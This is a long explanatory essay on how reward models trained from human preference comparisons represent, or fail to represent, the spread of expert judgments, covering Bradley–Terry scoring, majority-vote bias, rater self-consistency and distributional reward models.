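# Measuring whether reward models reproduce expert label distributions

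## Reward models and the spread of judgments behind a label

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an AI system's response to estimate how highly people would rate it. Developers build reward models because many of the qualities they want from a chatbot, such as tact or sound medical advice, cannot be measured by a formula. People can recognise these qualities, but training a language model takes far more responses than people could read. Developers therefore collect a limited number of human judgments, fit a reward model to them, and adjust the language model towards responses that the reward model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

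*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) applied the procedure to simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the clip with the better behaviour, taking three to five seconds on average. Feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment was enough, because the reward model scored the rest. Contractors compared clips instead of giving numerical scores because Christiano and colleagues had found comparisons easier for people to provide in some domains.

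Developers of language models kept this format and replaced the clips with text. A *comparison* is a prompt with two candidate responses, A and B. A *rater* is anyone who chooses between them, and the choice is called a *label*. An *expert* is a rater with professional competence in the subject, such as a cardiologist who judges answers about heart drugs.

### From choices to scores

To make a reward model, developers usually start from a language model that already follows instructions. As *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) describes the standard design, they add one linear layer at the end of the network, so that its output for a prompt and a response is a single number. Call the two numbers for a comparison r_A and r_B. The raters never supplied numbers, only choices, so training needs a rule that connects the two. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model,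 which two statisticians published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring A depend only on the difference between the scores:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.00 and B a score of 1.15. The difference is 0.85 and e^−0.85 is about 0.43, so q is 1 / 1.43, or about 0.70. A difference of zero would give 0.50, and a difference of −0.85 would give 0.30. Christiano and colleagues note the similarity to chess, where the gap between two players' Elo ratings is used to estimate how often one will beat the other. Adding five to both scores does not change q, which is one reason *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

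Training then adjusts the network to make the recorded choices more probable. When the label is A, the penalty (the "loss") is −ln q, which is 0.36 at q = 0.70 and 0.01 at q = 0.99. This method is old by the field's standards, but *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) still uses this loss to train its reward models.

A q of 0.70 could describe either a population of raters or a single rater. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out one group of assumptions that leads to the formula. Each response has a fixed underlying value. Each rater adds a personal bias to the value of each response and picks the response with the higher total. The difference between a rater's two biases varies across raters according to a standard logistic distribution, which is the same for every comparison. Under these assumptions,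 a q of 0.70 means that 70% of the raters in the population would choose A. The paper adds that the same formula follows if the randomness is in the act of choosing, in which case q could instead be the probability that one undecided rater chooses A. Only labels from several raters on the same comparison can distinguish the two interpretations.

Assuming a single curve for every comparison also limits how a reward model can represent disagreement. With one score per response, it can do so only by moving the two scores closer together. It must therefore give a small score difference both to two nearly identical answers and to two answers that divide experts evenly. Distributional reward models relax this restriction by outputting a distribution of scores or labels instead of one number.

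### Seven specialists out of ten

Take a comparison that ten specialists have judged. The prompt is a patient's question about a drug. Seven of the ten prefer answer A, which is direct and easy to follow, and three prefer answer B, which is longer and covers a rare side effect. Four quantities describe the case:

- *p* is the share of a stated population of raters who would prefer A if every one of them judged the comparison. With only two options this one number gives the whole *label distribution*, since everyone else prefers B.
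- *n* is the number of raters who actually labelled the comparison, here 10.
- *p̂* ("p-hat"), the *vote share*, is the share of those n raters who preferred A, here 0.7.
- *q*, the *predicted share*, is the share preferring A that one reads from the reward model.

The vote share p̂ can differ considerably from p, the share of the wider profession that would choose A. If the profession were evenly split, so that p was 0.5, ten specialists drawn at random would still give A seven or more votes about 17% of the time. *Judging with Confidence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) also treats the vote share as an estimate of the population's share. The estimate is right on average, and its variance shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of raters. With a single rater, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, whatever p is.

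A dataset can store the ten votes in two ways. A *soft label* keeps the share of votes for A, 0.7. A *hard label* keeps only one answer, usually the majority's, which here is "A wins". *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual record of a comparison as having three fields: the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected response. A vote of 7 to 3 and a vote of 10 to 0 produce identical records in this format, so the record doesn't show that three specialists were worried about the side effect.

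The loss shows what this does to training. For a soft label one weights the penalty by the votes, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), and the two kinds of label then pull the reward model towards different predictions:

| Predicted share q | Score difference | Loss on the hard label "A wins" | Loss on the soft label 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.61 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.01 | 1.39 |

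With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as q approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest at q = 0.70, and the near-certain prediction has the highest loss of the three. Ten separate records, seven for A and three for B, have the same effect as the soft label because their average loss is the same.

A reward model, however, learns from many comparisons. Suppose thousands of similar comparisons all have a p of 0.7. If one randomly drawn specialist labels each of them, about 70% of the hard labels will favour A, and a reward model that treats the comparisons alike can still learn a q of 0.70. Hard labels from single raters are therefore noisy but unbiased, whereas majority votes are biased. A panel of ten, with a coin toss to settle ties, would favour A on about 90% of these comparisons, so the reward model would learn a q of about 0.90. That q correctly estimates how often a panel's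 majority favours A, but it overstates the share of specialists who do.

Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, worked this out for a simplified labelling process in which all raters apply the same underlying rule with independent errors. A classifier fit to majority votes still points in the right direction, but its scores are too large by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of raters. A classifier fit to all the individual labels recovers the correct scale if the statistical model is right. If the model is wrong about how raters choose, the majority-vote classifier can recover the direction better, and Cheng and colleagues see practical value in cleaned labels for such cases. Majority votes may therefore suit someone who only wants to pick the more popular response, but they are unsuitable for recovering p.

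Typical alignment datasets nevertheless collapse several raters' votes into one majority label, even where the raters disagreed (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*). For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues had to obtain the individual labels for two well-known datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, from their creators, because the published versions held only aggregated labels. The original release of HelpSteer2 had also dropped the samples with high disagreement. Cheng and colleagues cite an older example from medicine. In a public collection of skin-lesion images, a consensus of physicians determined which lesions counted as benign, and the published data do not record how much the physicians disagreed.

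Some minority votes are surely mistakes, but Li and colleagues note that disagreement is common even among qualified raters, partly because they define problems or weigh evidence differently. Discarding the spread also does not make the result neutral. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) makes this point using social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision: a score that developers fit to pooled comparisons reflects an aggregation rule, and the choice of raters and loss function is part of that rule.

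### Why accuracy does not reveal the loss

Developers most often test a reward model by its accuracy on held-out comparisons. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), a reward model gets one point for each comparison where it scores the rater's chosen response higher, half a point for a tie and nothing otherwise, and its accuracy is the average over all comparisons. The pairwise test in *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, also counts only which response scores higher.

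In the example of the specialists, who split 7 to 3 in favor of A, a reward model with a q of 0.51 and one with a q of 0.99 each earn one point against the label "A wins". Both are wrong about the group, since the first predicts a nearly even split and the second predicts near-unanimity. Scoring them against the ten individual votes does not distinguish them either. Each matches seven of the ten votes, for an accuracy of 0.7, which is also what a reward model with a q of exactly 0.70 would get. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the score difference, so multiplying every score by ten would not change accuracy on any dataset, even though it would move q in the example from 0.70 to 0.9998.

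Real reward models can also have nearly the same accuracy but differ in how well their outputs identify disagreement among raters. On MultiPref, Zhang and colleagues compared a standard Bradley–Terry reward model, trained on majority labels, with a distributional one. The models' accuracies were 0.663 and 0.664, respectively. Zhang and colleagues then measured how well each model's output separated comparisons on which raters seriously disagreed from those on which they agreed, using AUROC, for which random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The standard model scored 0.458, slightly worse than guessing, and the distributional model scored 0.615. Training the standard model on every rater's label instead of the majority's gave 0.438.

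Whether exaggerated score differences matter depends on how a developer uses the reward model. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model exists to pick out good responses, so it need only rank them correctly. This holds if a developer generates a hundred responses and keeps the one with the highest score, because stretching the scores doesn't change their order. In reinforcement learning, however, developers usually penalise the language model for drifting away from its starting point, and Halpern and colleagues show that the best solution under such a penalty depends on the size of the score difference. With a penalty of strength 1 and a language model that initially produced A and B equally often, a difference of 0.85 leads it to produce A in 70% of the cases where it produces one of the two, and a difference of 4.60 leads to 99%. The ranking alone decides the outcome only as the penalty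 shrinks towards zero. An exaggerated q can therefore turn a real split among specialists into a language model that almost never gives the minority's answer.

Accuracy remains a sensible measure of whether a reward model finds the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues call it "ill-suited" for judging whether the model reproduces the fractions in which raters divide, and *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends also checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and observed shares. But there is little data on the observed shares for experts. Each comparison in MultiPref, for example, has four labels, two from crowdworkers and two from domain experts, so the experts' vote share can only be 0, 0.5 or 1 when both state a preference. A q of 0.70 cannot equal any of these, even if exactly 70% of all such experts would prefer A. It is therefore unclear how to tell whether q matches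 p for experts, since p describes a whole profession and the data hold the votes of only one or two of its members.

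## What counts as the expert distribution

The share p of specialists who prefer answer A depends on which specialists are included. Suppose that 80% of cardiologists prefer the direct answer to the patient's drug question, but only 50% of general practitioners do. With two cardiologists for every general practitioner, p is 0.70. With equal numbers it is 0.65, and with three general practitioners for every cardiologist it is about 0.58. Preferences within each specialty are the same in all three cases, but a reward model with a q of 0.70 matches p only in the first.

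Naming a profession may still be too vague to define an expert distribution. *Inter-observer variability between general pathologists and a specialist in breast pathology* found good agreement between generalists and the specialist on high-grade ductal carcinoma in situ (cancerous cells still confined to a milk duct), but low agreement on columnar cell lesions without atypia (abnormal-looking cells). A distribution for "pathologists" would therefore depend on how many generalists and specialists the researchers recruited. The word "expert" can be even vaguer. According to Zhang and colleagues, expertise in MultiPref was based on raters' education, such as whether they held a bachelor's or graduate degree.

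On a small panel, one rater can shift the target distribution. Raters in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026) marked whether items contained stigma. A new rater found it in 66.7% of items, while the two returning raters found it in 30.0% and 24.7%. Including the new rater raises the average rate from 27% to 40%. These figures don't show whether the new rater was careless, stricter or more perceptive.

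The distribution also depends on what the experts are asked and which labels they can choose. Raters in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) judged pairs of language-model responses on a five-point scale for form, for meaning and overall. The correlation between raters was 0.69 for form and 0.45 for meaning. The pathologists in *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging* were told to assume that a single slide represented the whole skin lesion. Without that instruction, some who agreed about the cells might have disagreed about whether the slide was representative. They also chose from more than 50 diagnostic terms. Two pathologists who picked neighbouring terms might have agreed if the only options were "benign" and "malignant".

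A complete target specifies the people, the question and the permitted answers. An example is "cardiologists with at least five years' practice in Germany, asked which answer they would rather a patient read, choosing A, B or a tie". A different target may be just as legitimate, but it has a different label distribution p.

### Four ways to get a split vote

Even with the target fixed, a vote of seven to three can come about in several ways:

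- *Different views.* Three specialists think a rare side effect is worth a longer answer, and seven do not.
- *Wavering.* Some specialists find the answers so close that they would choose differently on another day.
- *Different readings of the task.* Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.
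- *Mistakes.* A specialist overlooked a wrong dose, or clicked on the wrong answer.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, put similar distinctions into a statistical model. The label that rater i gives to item j on occasion t depends on five quantities:

label ~ f(μ_j + δ_ij, β_j, ρ_i, σ_ijt)

Here μ_j is the population's shared interpretation of the item, and δ_ij is this rater's stable departure from it. The term β_j is the item's ambiguity, which affects every rater, ρ_i is a habit the rater carries from item to item, such as strictness, and σ_ijt is whatever changes between occasions, such as fatigue. Differences of opinion and differences in how raters read the task both belong to δ_ij, because both are stable. Asking the same rater again cannot separate them, and Ghafouri and colleagues recommend other methods for that, including interviews about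 how raters understood the criteria. Mistakes can also belong to different terms. A slip of the mouse is part of σ_ijt, but a specialist who learned an outdated dose will make the same mistake every time.

Asking again does isolate the wavering. For one comparison, let θ_i be the probability that expert i would choose A on a random day, so that p is the average of θ_i over the population. The variance of a single vote then has two parts:

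p(1 − p) = variance of θ_i across experts + average of θ_i(1 − θ_i)

The variance of θ_i is the between-expert part, and the average of θ_i(1 − θ_i) is the within-expert part. If a is the share of experts who give the same answer twice, and the two answers are independent given θ_i, the within-expert part is (1 − a)/2. At p = 0.7, the total variance, p(1 − p), is 0.21. If 90% of the experts repeat their answer, the within-expert part is 0.05, and differences between experts account for the other 0.16, about three quarters of the total. If only 58% repeat it, the within-expert part is the whole 0.21. Every expert then has the same θ_i of 0.7, and the vote splits only because individual experts vary in their own answers.

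This affects the definition of p. If every expert in a profession has a θ_i of 0.7, about 70% would choose A on any given day, but 100% lean towards A. The definition used so far counts one judgment from each expert, so it gives 0.7. The share of experts who lean towards A is a different quantity, and it can't be estimated from one vote per expert, however many experts vote.

### How often experts agree with themselves

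Much of the evidence on how consistently experts judge the same case comes from pathologists, because researchers can give them the same slide months later. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* summarises earlier research in which pathologists re-read breast biopsies after six months. They agreed with their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers and 84% of DCIS, but for only 53% of benign samples with atypia. Much of the disagreement in a split vote on a sample with atypia could therefore come from individual pathologists' inconsistency.

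In *Leveraging digital pathology to enhance breast cancer diagnosis in low-resource settings*, two pathologists each assessed 100 specimens twice, two weeks apart, once on glass slides and once on digital ones. Their self-agreement on cancer grade was weak, with Cohen's kappas of 0.40 and 0.20 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), though the change of medium may explain part of this. The reported kappas for diagnosis are higher, at 0.91 and 0.86, but do not fit the published percentages. One pathologist made a positive diagnosis for 68% of specimens on glass and 59% on digital slides, so at least nine diagnoses must have changed, which limits kappa to about 0.81. The melanoma study has a cleaner design because its pathologists interpreted the same glass slides both times, at least eight months apart.

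Between-expert variation can also persist on a second reading. In *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas*, 15 pathologists estimated a marker of cell division in three tumours and assessed the same tumours again four months later. The spread between pathologists was as wide as before, with kappas of 0.01 to 0.04. The researchers also used three other tumours to compute a correction factor for each pathologist's tendency to read high or low, but it did not reduce the spread. In Chew and colleagues' terms, a general habit (ρ_i) was therefore not the main cause, which leaves wavering and differences specific to each tumour.

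An expert may also be consistent about one part of a judgment and not another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had one expert reader divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label each segment's function, more than once, months apart. The reader divided the texts in much the same places each time but labeled the segments differently.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* is the closest of these studies to preference data. Its raters judged some pairs of responses a second time with the order reversed. Their ratings moved by 0.21 to 0.33 points on average, depending on the attribute they were judging, which the study describes as high stability. But if every change were one point, an average of 0.33 would mean that a third of the repeated ratings had changed. Near the middle of a preference scale, one point is enough to turn a slight preference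 into a tie.

Ghafouri and colleagues found far larger swings in individual raters' scores in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The team classified 44 cases in which a rater's scores for identical content differed by at least 15 points, and judged that the rater had no real preference in 25 of them. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so the numbers do not give a rate for the whole dataset, and the raters were not chosen as experts. Specialists judging a question in their own field may well be more consistent, although the atypia results suggest that this depends on the question.

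### What Zhang and colleagues found behind disagreements

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement by reading the responses. They selected comparisons on which raters disagreed about the better response, leaving out those where every rater reported a tie or only a slight preference. These made up 39% of MultiPref and 24% of HelpSteer2. They developed a list of ten causes from 100 random examples per dataset. Three of them then independently labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, allowing more than one cause per example. Their agreement was moderate, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58 when the sets of causes had to match exactly. Krippendorff's alpha, a similar measure that here gave credit for partly overlapping sets, was 0.68 and 0.62.

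| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt open to several interpretations | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal over safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal over the system's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
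| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Each column adds up to more than 100% because causes overlap. The samples are small, and even with 100 examples, a frequency of 24% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points.

The 14% and 24% in the last row do not measure how often raters were wrong, because the category covers hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors in the *responses*. Zhang and colleagues explain that raters may fail to notice such an error or may differ over how much it matters. Failing to notice an error is a mistake, but giving it less weight may be a considered view. Raters can also make mistakes when the visible difference between two responses is their length.

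The researchers also inferred the causes afterwards, without asking the raters. The results may not carry over to professionals, because HelpSteer2's labels came from about 1,000 crowdworkers, and MultiPref defined expertise broadly. Physicians presumably also differ over length and format, but they might notice more factual errors and have more to say about which ones matter.

### Should a model reproduce the spread?

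The argument for reproducing the expert distribution is that disagreement among experts carries information, majority labels erase that information, and a model used in place of experts should retain it. The obvious objection is that some experts are wrong, and we should correct their errors instead of teaching them to a model.

The best test of whether disagreement carries information is to let raters withdraw their mistakes and see whether they still disagree. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this for 500 items that ask whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Four raters (the first author and Master's students in computational linguistics) gave labels with a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, they saw all the explanations without names and judged whether each made sense. A label counted as an error if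 the people who had given it no longer accepted any of their own explanations for it. At least one error appeared in 37.6% of the items, so the objection that disagreement reflects mistakes has some basis. But removing the errors only reduced the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so much of the disagreement survived. Some raters may have withdrawn a defensible label because a colleague's explanation persuaded them, in which case the procedure removed more than mistakes.

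Chew and colleagues analysed the same data and found that certain pairs of raters accepted each other's explanations more often than their general leniency would predict. They take this as evidence of stable differences in interpretation, but the evidence is weak because there were only four raters. They also warn that such a pattern would not prove that both views are valid. Specialists could form one group and novices the other, or two raters could share a bad rule of thumb. If the specialists know something the novices do not, the solution is to define the population more narrowly, though disagreement among the specialists would still be part of the target.

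Majority labels erase the spread of expert votes. This removes mistakes when the mistakes are independent and most raters are right, but it fails when mistakes lean the same way. *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, an evidence review, describes a comparison of prostate cancer grades given by 73 pathologists and 12 residents with those of an expert consensus. Measured against the consensus, 22.5% of the 1,700 gradings were too low and 7.0% were too high. If most of these pathologists grade a biopsy too low, the majority vote is also too low. Keeping the full spread would at least show that a minority had chosen the higher grade.

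The same figures are a problem for anyone who wants a model to imitate the profession. A model that reproduced these pathologists' distribution exactly would put more than a fifth of its probability on grades that the experts consider too low. Similarly, if 30% of physicians remember an outdated dose, a reward model should not treat that dose as 30% acceptable. Li and colleagues prove that when raters are divided, a one-sided verdict does worse than the true share on the usual scores for probability forecasts. But the proof assumes that the raters' share is the correct target, and the objection is that it may not be.

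The objection therefore holds for questions with a checkable answer, where the spread mainly shows how often experts err. It is much weaker where competent people weigh the same facts differently, as with the side effect in the drug example. A patient who consulted ten specialists would learn that three wanted the longer answer, but would not learn this from a model that gave a single confident verdict. A developer who retains the spread also doesn't have to follow it. Zhang and colleagues mention systems that refuse a request if anyone thinks it unsafe to comply. Such a rule lets a minority decide, and a developer can apply it only by knowing that the minority exists.

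On balance, the argument supports using the labels that remain after experts have had the chance to withdraw their own mistakes, rather than the raw votes. It does not support removing every label that colleagues reject, because that would bring back majority rule. In VariErr, keeping only labels that at least two of the other three raters accepted reduced the average to 1.28 labels per item.

### Two kinds of 50/50

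An even vote is the hardest case to interpret. In one profession, every specialist finds the two answers equally good. In another, half the specialists are certain that A is better and half are certain that B is. The table gives invented labels for ten members of each:

| Label | Indifferent specialists | Two firm camps |
|---|---|---|
| A much better | 0 | 5 |
| A slightly better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 8 | 0 |
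| B slightly better | 1 | 0 |
| B much better | 0 | 5 |
| Forced choice between A and B | about 5 to 5 | 5 to 5 |

With a forced choice, each vote is equally likely to be A or B in either profession, so asking more specialists would not tell the two professions apart. The total variance is 0.25 in both. It is all within experts when every specialist is indifferent (θ_i = 0.5), and all between experts when they are split into firm camps (θ_i = 0 or 1). Asking the same specialists again would reveal the difference, because about half of the indifferent ones would change their answer and nobody in the firm camps would. Offering a tie or a graded scale would reveal it the first time they are asked.

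A developer who uses the scores can choose either answer when experts are indifferent, but when they are evenly divided, half of them will object to whichever answer the system gives. Yet *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) notes that preference datasets seldom let people express indifference, because a label that favours neither response seems to convey no useful information.

Forced choices can make indifference look like a preference. *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) assumes that raters who must choose between tied responses pick each with equal probability. If raters instead tend to pick the longer response, indifferent experts might split 8 to 2, and the dataset would wrongly show a strong preference.

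MultiPref's raters could report a tie or say whether their preference was slight or significant, so Zhang and colleagues could identify comparisons in which some raters significantly preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other. These make up 11% of all comparisons in MultiPref and more than a quarter of its diverging comparisons. In HelpSteer2, they make up 15% of all comparisons and about 60% of the diverging ones. The figures for the two datasets are not quite comparable because HelpSteer2's raters scored each response separately from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted a gap of two points or more as a significant preference.

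A tie can be ambiguous too, because it may mean that the answers are equally good or that the expert has no basis for judging. The VariErr raters had a separate "I don't know" option and used it 331 times. Each added option makes the target more informative but harder to match. With the five labels in the table, the target is five shares that add up to 1. A standard reward model yields only q, so it doesn't predict how many experts would call a tie.

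## How to read a predicted distribution from a reward model

A reward model usually outputs a score, which evaluators must convert into the predicted share q before comparing it with experts' votes. Different conversions of the same output can give very different predictions, so a finding that a reward model matches or misses the expert distribution applies to the model and the conversion together.

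### One score per response

For a standard reward model, the logistic function converts the scores of two responses into the predicted probability that A is preferred to B, q = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Multiplying all scores by a positive constant, as in the earlier example, changes q but not the ranking of the responses.

The scale of the scores is meaningful only if the developer trained the model with this formula. Zhang and colleagues also trained reward models to predict raters' 1–5 scores, and for these they reported the difference between the two scores instead of a probability. If such a model predicts a 4 for A and a 3 for B, the logistic function would turn the difference of 1 into a q of 0.73. On a scale from 0 to 100, the same predictions would be 75 and 50, and q would be practically 1. A developer can rescale the difference by a constant fitted to held-out votes, which is called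 temperature scaling, but then q depends on those votes too.

Even correctly scaled scores cannot reproduce every set of expert shares. If q is 0.70 for A against B and 0.70 for B against C, the formula gives 0.84 for A against C, whatever the experts think of that pair. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied what the scores mean when raters do not fit the formula. They use *hidden context* to mean anything that influences a judgment but is not an input to the reward model, such as which expert gave the label. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs equally common, the fitted scores rank responses by Borda count, the average share of raters who prefer a response to each alternative.

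Giving each response a single score can put q, the predicted probability that one response is preferred to another, on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose 60% of specialists rank three answers A, B, C, and 40% rank them B, C, A. Then 60% prefer A to B. But B has the higher Borda count, because everyone prefers it to C, and the best-fitting scores give a q of about 0.42 for A against B. More labels would not help, since the error comes from using only one score per response.

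### A mean and a variance

Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response. In the Gaussian version, the output is a mean μ and a variance σ², and raters' scores for the response follow a normal distribution with these values. If the scores for A and B are independent, the share preferring A is

q = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. It is S-shaped like the logistic function. The architecture differs little from the standard one. In the version by Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, a language model processes the prompt and response, and two linear layers at the end compute the mean and the variance.

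A Gaussian model can also predict graded labels. Zhang and colleagues take the difference r_A − r_B between a rater's two scores and divide its range at fixed thresholds:

| Difference r_A − r_B | Predicted label |
|---|---|
| 1.5 or more | A significantly preferred |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | A slightly preferred |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | Tie |
| −1.5 to −0.5 | B slightly preferred |
| −1.5 or less | B significantly preferred |

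The area under the normal curve between two thresholds is the predicted share of that label. This lets the model distinguish some of the cases that a single q confuses. With a mean difference of zero and a standard deviation of 0.39, it predicts 80% ties and 10% slight preferences each way, matching the indifferent specialists in the earlier example. Representing specialists split into two firm camps takes the same mean and a very large standard deviation. About 62% of the predicted labels are significant preferences when the standard deviation is 3, and about 96% are when it is 30.

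A Gaussian has only one peak, so it can't reproduce some label distributions. For example, half the experts might slightly prefer A and half slightly prefer B, with no ties. A Gaussian model that treats A and B symmetrically peaks at zero, so it always predicts more ties than slight preferences for A.

With graded labels, q also depends on how ties are counted. If the difference has a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 1, the model predicts that 64% of raters prefer A, 27% report a tie and 9% prefer B. Leaving out the ties gives a q of 0.88, and dividing them equally between A and B gives 0.77.

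The independence assumption also matters because a q computed under it can differ from the one fitted in training. A rater who likes A will often like a similar answer B, so Zhang and colleagues include a correlation ρ between the two scores during training, which changes the variance of the difference to σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B. They set ρ to the share of raters who reported a tie, multiplied by a tuned constant between 0 and 1. That share is unknown for a new comparison, and their evaluation uses only the means and variances. If the means are 0.85 apart and both standard deviations are 1, q is 0.80 with a ρ of 0.5 but 0.73 with a ρ of zero.

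### Why choices alone do not fix the variance

If the means are 0.74 apart and both standard deviations are 1, q is 0.70, and it is still 0.70 if the means are 7.4 apart and both standard deviations are 10. Fang and colleagues prove that multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, or adding a constant to all means, leaves every choice probability unchanged. Statisticians call the scale and offset non-identifiable because no amount of choice data can determine them. The Bradley–Terry model avoids the scaling problem by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

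This doesn't affect a test of q alone, because all the equivalent solutions give the same q. It matters when someone reads σ as the amount of disagreement about a response, or applies thresholds such as 0.5 and 1.5 to a model trained only on binary choices. Multiplying every output by ten would turn most predicted ties into significant preferences. Training on graded labels, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes this ambiguity because the thresholds fix the scale.

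Fang and colleagues' solution for binary choices is to add two coarse labels for individual responses. Each of these *anchor labels* records whether the response's value exceeds a threshold, a low one τ₁ or a high one τ₂, which amounts to sorting responses into bad, normal and good. Let a₁ and a₂ be the probabilities of exceeding the two thresholds, and let z₁ and z₂ be the corresponding points on the standard normal curve, so that Φ(z₁) = a₁ and Φ(z₂) = a₂. Two equations then determine the two unknowns:

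σ = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

μ = τ₁ + σz₁

Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1, and a response has an 84% chance of exceeding the low one and a 31% chance of exceeding the high one. Then z₁ is about 1 and z₂ about −0.5, so σ is 2 / 1.5, or 1.33, and μ is 0.33. The developer trains the model by minimising the usual loss on the vote shares plus a weighted loss on the anchor labels. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, the learned means and standard deviations were strongly correlated without anchors, and adding anchors weakened this correlation.

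The proof assumes that the anchor labels and the preferences come from the same underlying distribution of values. In the experiments, however, the anchors came from an external reward model or from language models acting as judges. The researchers computed one score per response and set the thresholds at two quantiles of these scores. A single score contains no information about how much experts differ, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard the external score is to predict. The method also allows human anchor labels, so for an expert distribution, the natural choice would be to ask the experts whether each answer is bad, normal or good.

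Asking experts to choose among more than two answers would also reveal more. Suppose half the specialists rank three answers A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A. Every pair then splits 50/50, as it would if half ranked them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Asking for the best of the three would distinguish these cases, because nobody puts B first in the first case and half do in the second. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) considers Gaussian models in which the scores of different responses may be correlated. It proves that choices between two responses cannot determine the means and correlations, but choices of the best of three can, subject to some normalising constraints.

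### Ratings from 1 to 5

A categorical reward model predicts the share of raters who would give a response each rating on a scale. Zhang and colleagues trained such a classifier on HelpSteer2, with one output for each rating from 1 to 5. The predicted distribution doesn't have to be a bell curve, so the model can predict that half the raters give a 1 and half give a 5. It can't represent distinctions finer than the available ratings.

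Computing q from two rating distributions requires an assumption about which ratings come from the same person. Suppose half the experts give answer A a 5 and half give it a 3, while half give answer B a 4 and half give it a 2. If the experts who gave A a 5 gave B a 4, and the others gave A a 3 and B a 2, everyone prefers A and q is 1. If those who gave A a 5 gave B a 2, and the others gave A a 3 and B a 4, the experts split evenly and q is 0.5. Treating the ratings as independent gives 0.75. All three values of q are consistent with a perfect prediction of both distributions.

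Zhang and colleagues tested for disagreement without using q. They multiplied the predicted share of 1s by the predicted share of 5s and treated a high product as a sign of a divisive response. The product is 0.25 when the predicted ratings split evenly between 1 and 5, but zero when they split evenly between 2 and 4, even though raters also disagree in that case.

An older model for expert labels, from *Aligning Language Models with Human Preferences via a Bayesian Approach* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), has just two categories. The paper used about 17,000 replies to people seeking emotional support, each labelled by two to four experts. The model predicts the share of people who would find a reply acceptable. Because a vote share from so few experts can be extreme, the model learns from an adjusted share, so its predictions should not be expected to equal the raw votes. The acceptability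 shares of two replies also don't determine q. If 90% of experts accept A and 80% accept B, the share preferring A could be anywhere between 10% and 100%, because most experts may accept both and could prefer either.

### Votes within an ensemble

An ensemble is a set of reward models that score the same responses. Halpern and colleagues let each member vote for the response to which it gives the higher score, and q is the weighted share of votes for A:

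q = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + … + α_k v_k

Here v_j is 1 if member j scores A higher and 0 otherwise, and the weights α_j sum to 1. The first member is fit to the vote shares. Each later member is trained on the ensemble's remaining error, and then all the weights are recomputed. The ensembles had eight members, which can only produce multiples of 0.125 with equal weights, but unequal weights allow finer steps.

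One can also convert each member's score difference to a probability, q, with the logistic function and average the results. If q is 0.51 in favour of A for all eight members, the average is 0.51 but the vote share is 1.00. Halpern and colleagues trained their ensemble for voting, so the vote share is the right reading for it. For an ensemble of ordinary Bradley–Terry models, the average is usually better, because the developer trained each member to predict a probability.

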